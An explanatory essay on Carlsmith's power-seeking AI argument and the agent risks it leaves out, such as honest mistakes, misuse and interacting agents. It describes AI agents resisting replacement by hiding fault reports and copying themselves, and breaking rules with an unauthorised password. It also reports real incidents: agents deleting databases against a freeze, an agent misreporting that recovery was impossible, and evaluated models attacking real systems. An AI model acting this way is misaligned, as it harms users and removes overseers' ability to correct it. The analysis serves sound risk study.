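# Risks from AI agents that the power-seeking argument does not cover

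## The six-premise argument and its definitions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or ruin humanity's future in some other lasting way. One of the best-known arguments for taking this risk seriously is about power. A system that pursues a goal will usually get further with more money, more computing power and fewer people able to switch it off. If the goal is faulty and the system is capable enough, it may pursue these advantages against its builders' wishes, and humans may be unable to take them back.

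Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this thought into an argument with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates how likely each premise is and multiplies the estimates. He says near the start that there are many other ways to be worried about AI, including other ways it could lead to existential catastrophe. Which dangers from AI agents fall outside the argument depends a good deal on how he words the premises and defines their terms.

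### The premises

Carlsmith puts a deadline of 2070 on the argument, mainly because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see it proved right or wrong. The reasoning itself needs no particular date. Each premise takes the truth of all the earlier ones for granted. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
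2. Given that, there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Given 1 and 2, it is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage or something comparable.
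5. Given 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Under premise 3, it may be possible to build a safe system, but it is much easier to build an unsafe one that looks good enough to use. The trillion dollars in premise 4 sets the scale of the damage, at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A world could suffer that much damage and still be very far from the outcome in premise 5.

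### APS systems and language-model agents

Carlsmith calls the systems in premise 1 "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. He deliberately sets this bar low. The system need not match humans at every task, and several smaller systems working together can count as one. He acknowledges that some systems that meet this definition would not be very threatening.

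*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system meets the definition if it resembles a planner closely enough that describing it as one predicts its behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside it. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, meets this definition, but a thermostat does not.

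A system has *strategic awareness* if the world model it plans with represents, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

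Much of the current concern about AI agents involves language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that supplies a task and tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next request. This loop repeats until the task is done or some limit stops it. For example, a coding agent may open a file, change a line, run the tests, and return to the file when a test fails.

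Running in a loop is not enough to make such an agent an APS system. In 2021, Carlsmith considered models like GPT-3, an early language model that continued a given text. A model that merely produces an excellent business plan on request is not planning in his sense, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions in pursuit of an objective. An agent in a loop comes closer, because its text leads to action. It can meet the planning condition even if it has no objective until someone gives it a task, since his definition allows for systems that plan only within a single task. But it also needs advanced capability and strategic awareness, and its plans must draw on that awareness. An agent that reconciles invoices could do a lot of damage without meeting the definition.

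### The credences

Carlsmith gave each premise a credence (a subjective probability) that assumes the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
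| 4. High-impact misaligned power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and the two 40% figures lower it the most. On premise 3, he thinks it quite possible that training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking will help a lot. He is also unsure how often an unsafe system would look attractive to deploy. A system could look attractive by actively deceiving people, but that is a fairly specific route, and people will be watching for it. On premise 5, he expects the world to respond after a trillion dollars of damage, and he thinks the response might work. His 65% for premise 4 allows for the chance that earlier, smaller failures will frighten people into acting in time. His 20% doubt about premise 2 comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised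 systems, without strategic planning, will do the work people want done.

He asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that a long chain of premises makes the answer artificially low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. So he tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%. He concedes that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weak support. He regards the product as a lower bound.

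In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, his other four credences would multiply to just under 10%. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming, and that people will want them, would therefore barely account for the revision unless he also found the later premises more likely or gave more weight to power-seeking scenarios in which one of the premises is false. In 2021 he had allowed only a percentage point or two for such scenarios.

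A shorter version of the report, less than half as long, appeared later in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The shorter version keeps the estimate of more than 10% in its conclusion, which Carlsmith quotes in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but it words the premises more loosely. Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), reproduces these premises with two declared changes: it drops the conditions that link each premise to the earlier ones, and it names each premise. The resulting text is almost word for word the summary in the 2021 abstract. It refers to "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems" where the full 2021 list refers to APS systems, and it requires power-seeking in "high-impact ways" without giving a dollar figure.

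The looser wording barely changes what the argument covers, but the missing conditions are more likely to mislead. Disempowerment is much less likely on its own than it is *given* that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so multiplying six unconditional probabilities would count the same doubts several times.

### Unintended, misaligned, catastrophic

These premises rely heavily on the word "unintended", which Carlsmith leaves somewhat vague. He assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a shutdown ordered through the proper channels will generally count. An action can be surprising without being unintended. For example, AlphaGo's designers did not foresee each of its moves, but they intended it to play well. The classification is harder when a company thinks its system may well grab for power, does not want that to happen, and releases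 the system anyway. Carlsmith classes the resulting behaviour as unintended, though he admits that the choice "isn't particularly principled". The argument needs this choice because part of the case for premises 3 and 4 is that competition will push some developers to deploy systems they know to be risky. If foreseeing a danger counted as intending it, the argument would not cover those developers.

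*Misaligned behaviour* is the subset of unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives. Thorstad quotes the same definition from the 2025 chapter. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it was not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent but aimed at the wrong thing. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. He has no rigorous way to distinguish problems with objectives from other problems, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. This makes it harder to classify the failures of real agents, since an observer usually has to infer the objective.

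He also distinguishes a system that would never misbehave on any physically possible input from one that never misbehaves on the inputs it actually receives. The premises concern behavior on the inputs actually received. A system with dangerous tendencies that nothing ever triggers does not help make premise 4 true, so the circumstances of deployment matter as well as the system.

Carlsmith defines *power* roughly as anything that would be useful to many different agents with many different aims in a given environment, such as money, computing power or social influence. *Misaligned power-seeking* is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He illustrates the distinction with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply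 only one during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

*Disempowerment* means that nearly all humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the argument, this loss is permanent and imposed by AI systems outside human control. If people knowingly chose to share power with AI systems, that would not count as disempowerment, and Carlsmith thinks it might even be the right path.

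Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using *existential catastrophe* to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, his talk from the following year, describes it more simply as an event that could destroy the entire future. Extinction would qualify, but the definition does not require it. The sixth premise, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is separate because humans could in principle lose all power to systems that went on to make something good of the world. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely and gives the premise a credence of 95%.

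### Why power-seeking

Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking AI from other dangerous technologies by how the system behaves after it fails. A crashed plane or a melted reactor does passive damage. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread or to get around the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking agent does look for ways around the people trying to stop it. It may behave well in tests in order to be released, copy itself to computers its owners do not know about, or find people willing to help it. It may also become harder to catch as it improves, because it can better predict which attempts people would notice. Fewer visible failures could then mean either that developers have solved the problem or that the systems have become more careful.

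A system that does not seek power can only do as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore sees much less reason to think that people would let the problem grow into an existential catastrophe rather than notice and correct it. This reasoning assumes that nobody has already given the system the means to do irreversible harm, and that whoever can stop it wants to.

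The argument also needs a reason why a faulty objective would lead to power-seeking. The usual one is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so an agent with a faulty objective and a good understanding of the world will tend to seek it. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps because these affected who won. Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. The grid system, for example, might plan in sophisticated ways to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had steered it away from them.

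Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent reach a goal, this does not show that the agent will pursue power, since agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Premises 5 and 6 require the stronger claim that many AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no good argument for it. The known cases of training gone wrong mostly involve simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

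The demand for a stronger argument is fair, but the test with GPT-4o adds little to it. Carlsmith had already pointed out that a system's clear knowledge of how people want it to behave may reveal little about its objectives or how it will act once deployed. If Thorstad is right, he has weakened the case for risk from misaligned power-seeking, but not for dangers that don't depend on it.

### One dominant system or many

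Carlsmith's argument concerns whether nearly all humans end up permanently disempowered, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He gives the example of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. A common misreading restricts the argument to a single AI system that outgrows all the others and takes over the world, a restriction Carlsmith rejects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such outcomes, which he called unipolar, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and they have influenced the debate since.

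The premises don't require any single system to come close to world domination. Premise 4 concerns the damage the systems cause collectively, and premise 5 counts their power-seeking "in aggregate". Many misaligned systems of similar ability, some competing and some cooperating, could satisfy both. He also doesn't assume a sudden jump in capabilities or a system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks the human position would be tenuous once basically all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and were driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. Much of the power could change hands peacefully, as the systems sold goods and services that people wanted to buy.

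Having many systems would not make the outcome certain, because they might obstruct one another and humans would have better defences than in 2021, including AI systems that behave as intended. Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which people share power with misaligned systems they can no longer remove, but he doubts it would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to take more power.

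The aggregate in premise 5 can cover any number of systems, but it includes only their misaligned power-seeking. If thousands of agents did terrible harm through the way they interacted, and none of them was seeking power, that harm would not count. Carlsmith disagreed with the researcher Andrew Critch, who wanted the field to concentrate on settings with many people and many AI systems.

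## How to tell whether a risk falls outside the argument

Misaligned power-seeking is the smallest of several problems that fit inside one another. Carlsmith calls the largest "making AI go well", meaning that AI's effects on the world are good, or at least not catastrophic, and he leaves much of it aside. Within it lies the narrower problem of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. Some failures to do so come from a system's objectives, and some of those lead the system to seek power. A danger can fall outside the argument at any of these steps, and five questions help to find where:

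1. Does a human intend the harm?
2. Does the harm come from an AI system's objectives, or from an error?
3. Does any AI system seek power?
4. Does the harm come from one system, or from interactions among systems and the institutions around them?
5. Does it end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone?

The argument covers a danger if no human intends the harm, the harm comes from an AI system's objectives, those objectives lead the system to seek power, and nearly all humans permanently lose their power as a result. The number of systems involved doesn't decide the matter alone, since the premises allow for any number. But asking how many are involved identifies harms that nobody could explain by examining the objectives of any one system.

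Systems can also be hard to count, because several programs can together form one agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with separate programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single program pursues higher earnings within the law, but the combination does, so he treats it as a planning agent. If the combination's objective were faulty, the argument could cover it.

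Errors and faulty objectives can be hard to tell apart. If the distinction fails, Carlsmith suggests looking at unintended behaviour instead of alignment, or simply at catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. This would bring errors into the argument, but he notes that not all catastrophic behaviour grows in the way that power-seeking does.

### One power grid, seven ways

Suppose an energy ministry puts an AI agent in charge of a national power grid. The agent forecasts demand, sets the output of each power station, buys electricity on an exchange, and can disconnect any district. The ministry wants it to keep everyone supplied at a reasonable cost and within the operating rules. Suppose also that the agent is an APS system.

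The table gives seven versions of what happens next. None passes the fifth question by itself, because a blackout in one country leaves most of humanity in charge of its own affairs. The last column therefore covers the case where similar events happen in many places and people cannot undo them.

| What the agent does | Human intends harm? | Objectives or error? | AI seeks power? | Where the harm arises | Covered? |
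|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists replacement to protect its objective | No | Objectives | Yes | One system | Yes |
| Misreads a sensor | No | Error | No | One system | No |
| Breaks rules to meet a target | No | Objectives | Perhaps, for a while | One system | In part |
| Obeys an official who cuts off opponents | Yes, the official | Neither | No, the official does | One system and a government | No |
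| Carries out an outsider's sabotage | Yes, the outsider | Error about who is in charge | No | One system | No |
| Leaves the ministry unable to run the grid | No | Neither | No | An institution | No |
| Bids against another agent until supply fails | No | Neither | Only as its owner intends | Two systems | No |

In the first version, training has left the agent with the objective of keeping the number of *recorded* outages low. It does this partly by cutting off districts whose meters don't report. The ministry plans to replace the agent, which predicts that its successor will not keep that number low. It hides the fault reports that prompted the plan and copies itself to the ministry's backup computers. Carlsmith lists both backup copies and resistance to being shut off as examples of power-seeking. If enough systems did such things and kept the power they gained, premises 4 and 5 would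 be true.

In the sensor case, the agent makes an honest mistake. It pursues the intended goal but is wrong about the facts. A faulty sensor gives a normal reading for an overheating line, so the agent sends more current through it, and the line fails and causes neighbouring lines to fail too. Engineers then take the agent off the grid, and it does not resist. Being aligned, in Carlsmith's sense, does not limit how much harm such a mistake can do. In his example, Bob wants only to maximise paperclips and builds Fred to want the same. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if his efforts reduce the number of paperclips and kill Bob.

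Rule-breaking is harder to classify. The minister sets a target of no outages all winter, and the agent meets it by overloading transformers and using an engineer's password to disable a safety lock. It is a reckless agent, one that exceeds its limits to complete a task but has no goals beyond the winter and doesn't seek lasting power. Yet the password gives it access that nobody granted, and Carlsmith counts unauthorised channels of influence as power, so its conduct may still meet his definition of misaligned power-seeking. He says that systems with short-term objectives have weaker incentives to deceive people or gather resources, and are more likely to give up power when they have finished with it, but that a very capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time.

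When an official orders an obedient AI agent to cut off districts that support the opposition, the official is the one seeking power. The result could still look like premise 5, which allows for a few people keeping their power while nearly everyone else loses theirs. A commenter raised this under Carlsmith's 2021 forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Carlsmith had listed eleven mechanisms that could help an AI system gain power, and the commenter thought ten of them would work just as well for a small group of people with advanced AI. Carlsmith replied that misuse worried him too, and that the line between misuse and misalignment could blur, but that he had chosen to focus on misalignment. He said one practical difference is that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

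A harm can be unintended by an agent's designers and still fall outside the argument, as some sabotage by outsiders does. If someone steals an operator's login and orders a blackout in the capital, the designers didn't intend the blackout, but the agent's objective, to follow authorised operators, is sound. The agent is mistaken only about who is giving the order, and it isn't trying to gain power. If the saboteur instead altered the agent's weights, the numbers that training sets, this would not show that the original system was misaligned. Carlsmith judges alignment by how a system responds to information that reaches it through the intended channels. He compares tampering with its weights to brain surgery on a soldier, who may not stay loyal afterwards.

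The ministry loses control more slowly. Over ten years it closes its training school and doesn't replace the engineers who retire. When a new minister wants people to run the grid again, nobody knows how. If the agent did nothing to bring this about, the argument doesn't cover it. But Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include efforts to increase human reliance on AI and to weaken human institutions. If the agent had talked the ministry into closing the school because this served a faulty objective, the argument would cover the case. The outcome would be the same either way, and an investigator might struggle to tell the two cases apart.

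This case also doesn't fit Carlsmith's exception for people who knowingly share power with AI, because the ministry chose each saving without choosing to become helpless.

In the last version, a neighbouring country's grid also has an agent, and both agents buy electricity from the same reserve plants. Each responds to the other's bids by bidding higher and booking further ahead. The price reaches the exchange's ceiling, the exchange suspends trading, and both countries run short of electricity at the evening peak. Both agents are acquiring resources, which is a kind of power, but their owners asked them to. Carlsmith points out that systems with good objectives also have reasons to seek some forms of power, and that the objectives can specify which forms are acceptable. If the two agents had secretly agreed to create a shortage to serve faulty objectives, that would have been illicit coordination,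 which he lists among his examples of power-seeking.

### Three kinds of gap

People who say that the argument misses something may mean different things. Some may have found a risk that its definitions exclude, such as the misread sensor, the official's order or the bidding war. Better evidence about whether AI systems seek power would not help anyone estimate how likely these risks are, so each needs a separate argument.

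A risk may also fit the premises even though the argument describes it poorly. The rule-breaking agent can meet the definition of misaligned power-seeking, but much of Carlsmith's explanation concerns systems that behave well until they can take power and keep it. Someone who estimated premise 4 by asking how many systems would plot for lasting power could leave out reckless agents, and someone who watched only for concealment and patience could miss an agent that openly breaks a safety rule.

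Finally, the premises may cover a route whose probability is disputed. Resistance to replacement is the clearest example. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad takes Carlsmith's six premises as a leading formulation of the argument. He questions whether a faulty objective leads to power-seeking. This is a question about how likely the route is, and no redefinition would settle it. Carlsmith also already includes cases with many competing AI systems, so someone who thinks these systems would keep one another in check is disputing the 40% he gives to premise 5.

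### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes that do come from power-seeking AI, because one could happen without all six premises being true. He gives three examples in a footnote:

- A misaligned system might get loose without anyone deciding to deploy it, even though it wasn't attractive to deploy. Premise 3 could then be false.
- People might build and deploy such systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2.
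- Systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway.

In the thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter expected most exceptions to involve premises 2 and 3, because premise 1 is fairly weak and nearly any catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking would make premises 4 to 6 true. Another commenter gave an example that fits. Suppose alignment is easy for anyone who takes basic care, so premise 3 is false, but a reckless teenager builds a misaligned APS system in a basement. The teenager doesn't intend any harm, so this isn't quite misuse, but it could still be a catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking.

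Carlsmith would add a "percentage point or two" to his 5% for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". That implies that between about a sixth and a little over a quarter of the power-seeking risk lies outside the six premises. In the thread he gave a looser bound, saying that the premises captured most of his own credence and that he didn't think the exceptions made up more than, for example, half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would have been about 10%.

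He also wrote that he had not yet heard strong candidates for scenarios outside the premises, for example, ones that could account for more than two-thirds of the power-seeking risk. This is a high bar, because scenarios that made up only a third of the risk would fall well short of it but still raise his total by half.

The extra percentage point or two covers only power-seeking. In another footnote, Carlsmith says he has left out catastrophes in which AI "empower[s] human actors in the wrong ways" and those in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. He gives no figure for either. The 5% is therefore not his estimate of the total danger from AI, though readers could easily mistake it for one. One commenter in the thread warned that a narrow definition of "misaligned AI" moves some dangers into other categories and makes the estimate smaller, which can give a false sense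 of security. The commenter asked Carlsmith to also publish a figure for all AI-related existential risk.

### Why a missing route is not a refutation

Carlsmith estimates the probability of one route to existential catastrophe, so finding another route doesn't make any of his premises false. It would be a mistake, though, to assess only the route he describes and conclude that AI agents are safe.

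Another route to catastrophe can still change the estimate if it happens first. If a small group used obedient AI to take lasting control of the world in 2040, it might never deploy the misaligned systems that premise 4 describes. In some futures, this catastrophe would then replace Carlsmith's, which is one reason not to add up the probabilities of several routes as if they were unrelated.

When Carlsmith explains why he focuses on power-seeking, he calls it the "most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior". This claim isn't one of the six premises, but a route the argument excludes could also undermine it. A convincing account of how honest mistakes could lead to human extinction would count against the claim, but one of how obedient AI could lead to permanent dictatorship would not, because the person in control intends what the AI does.

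Risks outside the argument would also remain if the argument were wrong. If researchers proved that no AI system would ever seek power against its designers' wishes, the ministry could remove the first of the seven versions from its list, but the faulty sensor would still show a cool line.

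## Honest mistakes by agents with high-stakes authority

Carlsmith describes a trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price. This is a simple case of an honest mistake, because the system is trying to make money, as its designer wants, and the fault is in its forecast. Google DeepMind also treats honest mistakes as a separate kind of risk. An AI agent can make them about the facts or about what its own action will do.

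In a footnote, Carlsmith considers an objection to the trading example. If the system has its forecasts backwards and nobody can fix them, its designer would rather it tried to *lose* money, so in that sense it is trying to do something its designer doesn't want. Carlsmith replies that calling the system aligned depends on a common-sense reading of the objectives and abilities people have in mind for it. He thinks the distinction between error and misalignment can be useful even when it is hard to make. The distinction is clear for the trading system, but less clear when an agent's objective affects which facts it accepts.

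### How small errors become large ones

Most mistakes do limited damage because people catch them in time. Noticing and correcting them is harder when an agent has authority to take irreversible actions, such as sending a payment abroad or firing a missile, and when it acts faster than people can check.

Suppose a group of agents takes a million irreversible actions a day and gets only one in 100,000 wrong. The agents will still make ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year. At 30 seconds per action, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If nobody checks and a fault goes unnoticed for an hour, the agents will take about 42,000 more actions in that time.

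If the errors are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the daily total stays near ten. A day with 30 or more would come about once in 11,000 years. An insurer could plan for that, as long as no single action can do unlimited harm.

Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, which misreads one rare date format. On most days the format doesn't appear and nothing goes wrong. Once every 1,000 days, a supplier's software update sends many agents dates in that format, and they take 10,000 wrong actions that day. The average is still ten errors a day. In the extreme case, all million actions go wrong on one day in 100,000, and the average is the same.

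Ordinary testing can miss such errors. A developer that ran 300,000 representative tests without an error could be about 95% confident that the average error rate was below one in 100,000, if errors were independent. But if no test contained the rare date format, the developer would learn nothing about how the agent handles it. Using models from several developers would help only if the models made different mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that models' errors become highly similar as the models get larger and more capable.

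A recent failure in American air traffic control shows how a shared fault can spread, though AI doesn't seem to have caused it. On 13 November 2026, routine work to replace copper connections with fibre at a remote site appeared to trigger a flood of data. The trouble reached 17 of the country's 22 air route traffic control centres, and traffic resumed less than five hours after the trouble began, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The contractor had done the same kind of work thousands of times without this problem. Investigators had not found the root cause, but officials said the Federal Aviation Administration's new AI system had no link to the stoppage (ABC News, *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026).

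### Do failures repeat or scatter?

*The Hot Mess of AI* offers some evidence on whether copies of one model would fail together. Its authors gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that picks the same wrong option every time, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent. Because it is a proportion, a model can make fewer errors than another and still score higher.

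The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions tend to take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about as accurate.

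The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

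Several critics think this goes too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper shifts between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

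RobertM's objection matters most for honest mistakes, because bias is different from a bad objective. An agent that misreads the same date format every time has high bias even if its objective is exactly what its designers intended. An agent with a bad objective could pursue it erratically and score high on variance. We therefore can't tell from the results what share of failures are honest mistakes.

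In the worked example, errors from variance behave like the independent errors, which stay near ten a day, while errors from bias can affect every copy at once. If the trend holds for newer models, long tasks will bring more failures that are hard to predict but don't happen everywhere on the same day. Averaging 32 answers cut variance to about one thirty-second of its original level but didn't change bias. An agent acting in the world usually can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

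### Agents that destroyed data

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. This is close to a pure honest mistake, because the task was harmless and nothing suggests that deleting the files served any objective.

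A case from April 2026 involved more authority. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* concludes that permissions, not prompts, determine what damage is possible. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full. It also widened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Such a delay allows a mistaken deletion to be reversed, though it doesn't make the agent less likely to make the mistake.

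The best-known case is less clearly an honest mistake. In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. If the agent understood the freeze and went ahead anyway, it was reckless and not merely mistaken. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself.

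The cause of a mistake can also be disputed. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who said that an AI agent had erased a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, but the programme will air months late.

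The outages that hit American banks and other services in November 2026 are weaker evidence about agents than some headlines implied, such as one in *Fortune* that described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), published in the same magazine a day later, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages, and a failure at the National Security Agency, to botched repairs of software flaws that AI tools had found. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* also attributes these failures to the repairs, but finds no single cause behind all the outages that week.

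On this account, people installed faulty fixes because AI was finding flaws faster than they could test the fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Even if he is right, requiring human approval for every action gives little protection when the human has no time to check.

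### Three breaches during testing

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which three of its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers, and was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed.

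The three models reached different conclusions about their targets:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and assumed that it was part of the exercise. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and released malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.
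- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. When it found evidence that one of them was real, it stopped.

The research model comes closest to an honest mistake, since it stopped once it corrected its belief. Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse. Anthropic writes that the models that kept going assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. An agent that continues after learning that its target is real is at least close to reckless.

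Carlsmith's distinction is hardest to apply to the Mythos case. The model's false belief was also convenient, because it let the task continue. If training rewards a model for completing challenges, the model may learn to accept whatever conclusion lets it finish. Its false beliefs would then come partly from its objective. One run can't show that this happened, but an investigator who recorded only "the model thought it was a simulation" would miss the possibility.

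Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the transcripts. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

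### Could a mistake be existential?

The counterargument is Carlsmith's point that agents that make honest mistakes, unlike power-seeking agents, don't resist correction. The data-loss cases mostly support him, since Baude, PocketOS and Lemkin all got their data back and no agent tried to stop them.

But mistakes have to be corrected in time, and an agent can unintentionally hinder that. If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that recovery was impossible, the loss might have become permanent.

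Mistakes with weapons are the most convincing example of errors that people couldn't correct in time. Suppose an agent with authority to launch nuclear missiles misreads radar data as an attack and launches them. The launch would be irreversible within minutes, and the other side's retaliation would make the disaster much larger, all without any AI system seeking power. But a government would first have to give an agent launch authority, and governments have strong reasons not to. It is also unclear whether a nuclear war, even one that killed billions of people, would permanently ruin humanity's future, which it would have to do to count as an existential catastrophe.

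Critical infrastructure is a weaker example. A shared error could cut power and water in many countries and kill a great many people, but engineers would start trying to restore service immediately. The result would be existential only if they failed almost everywhere.

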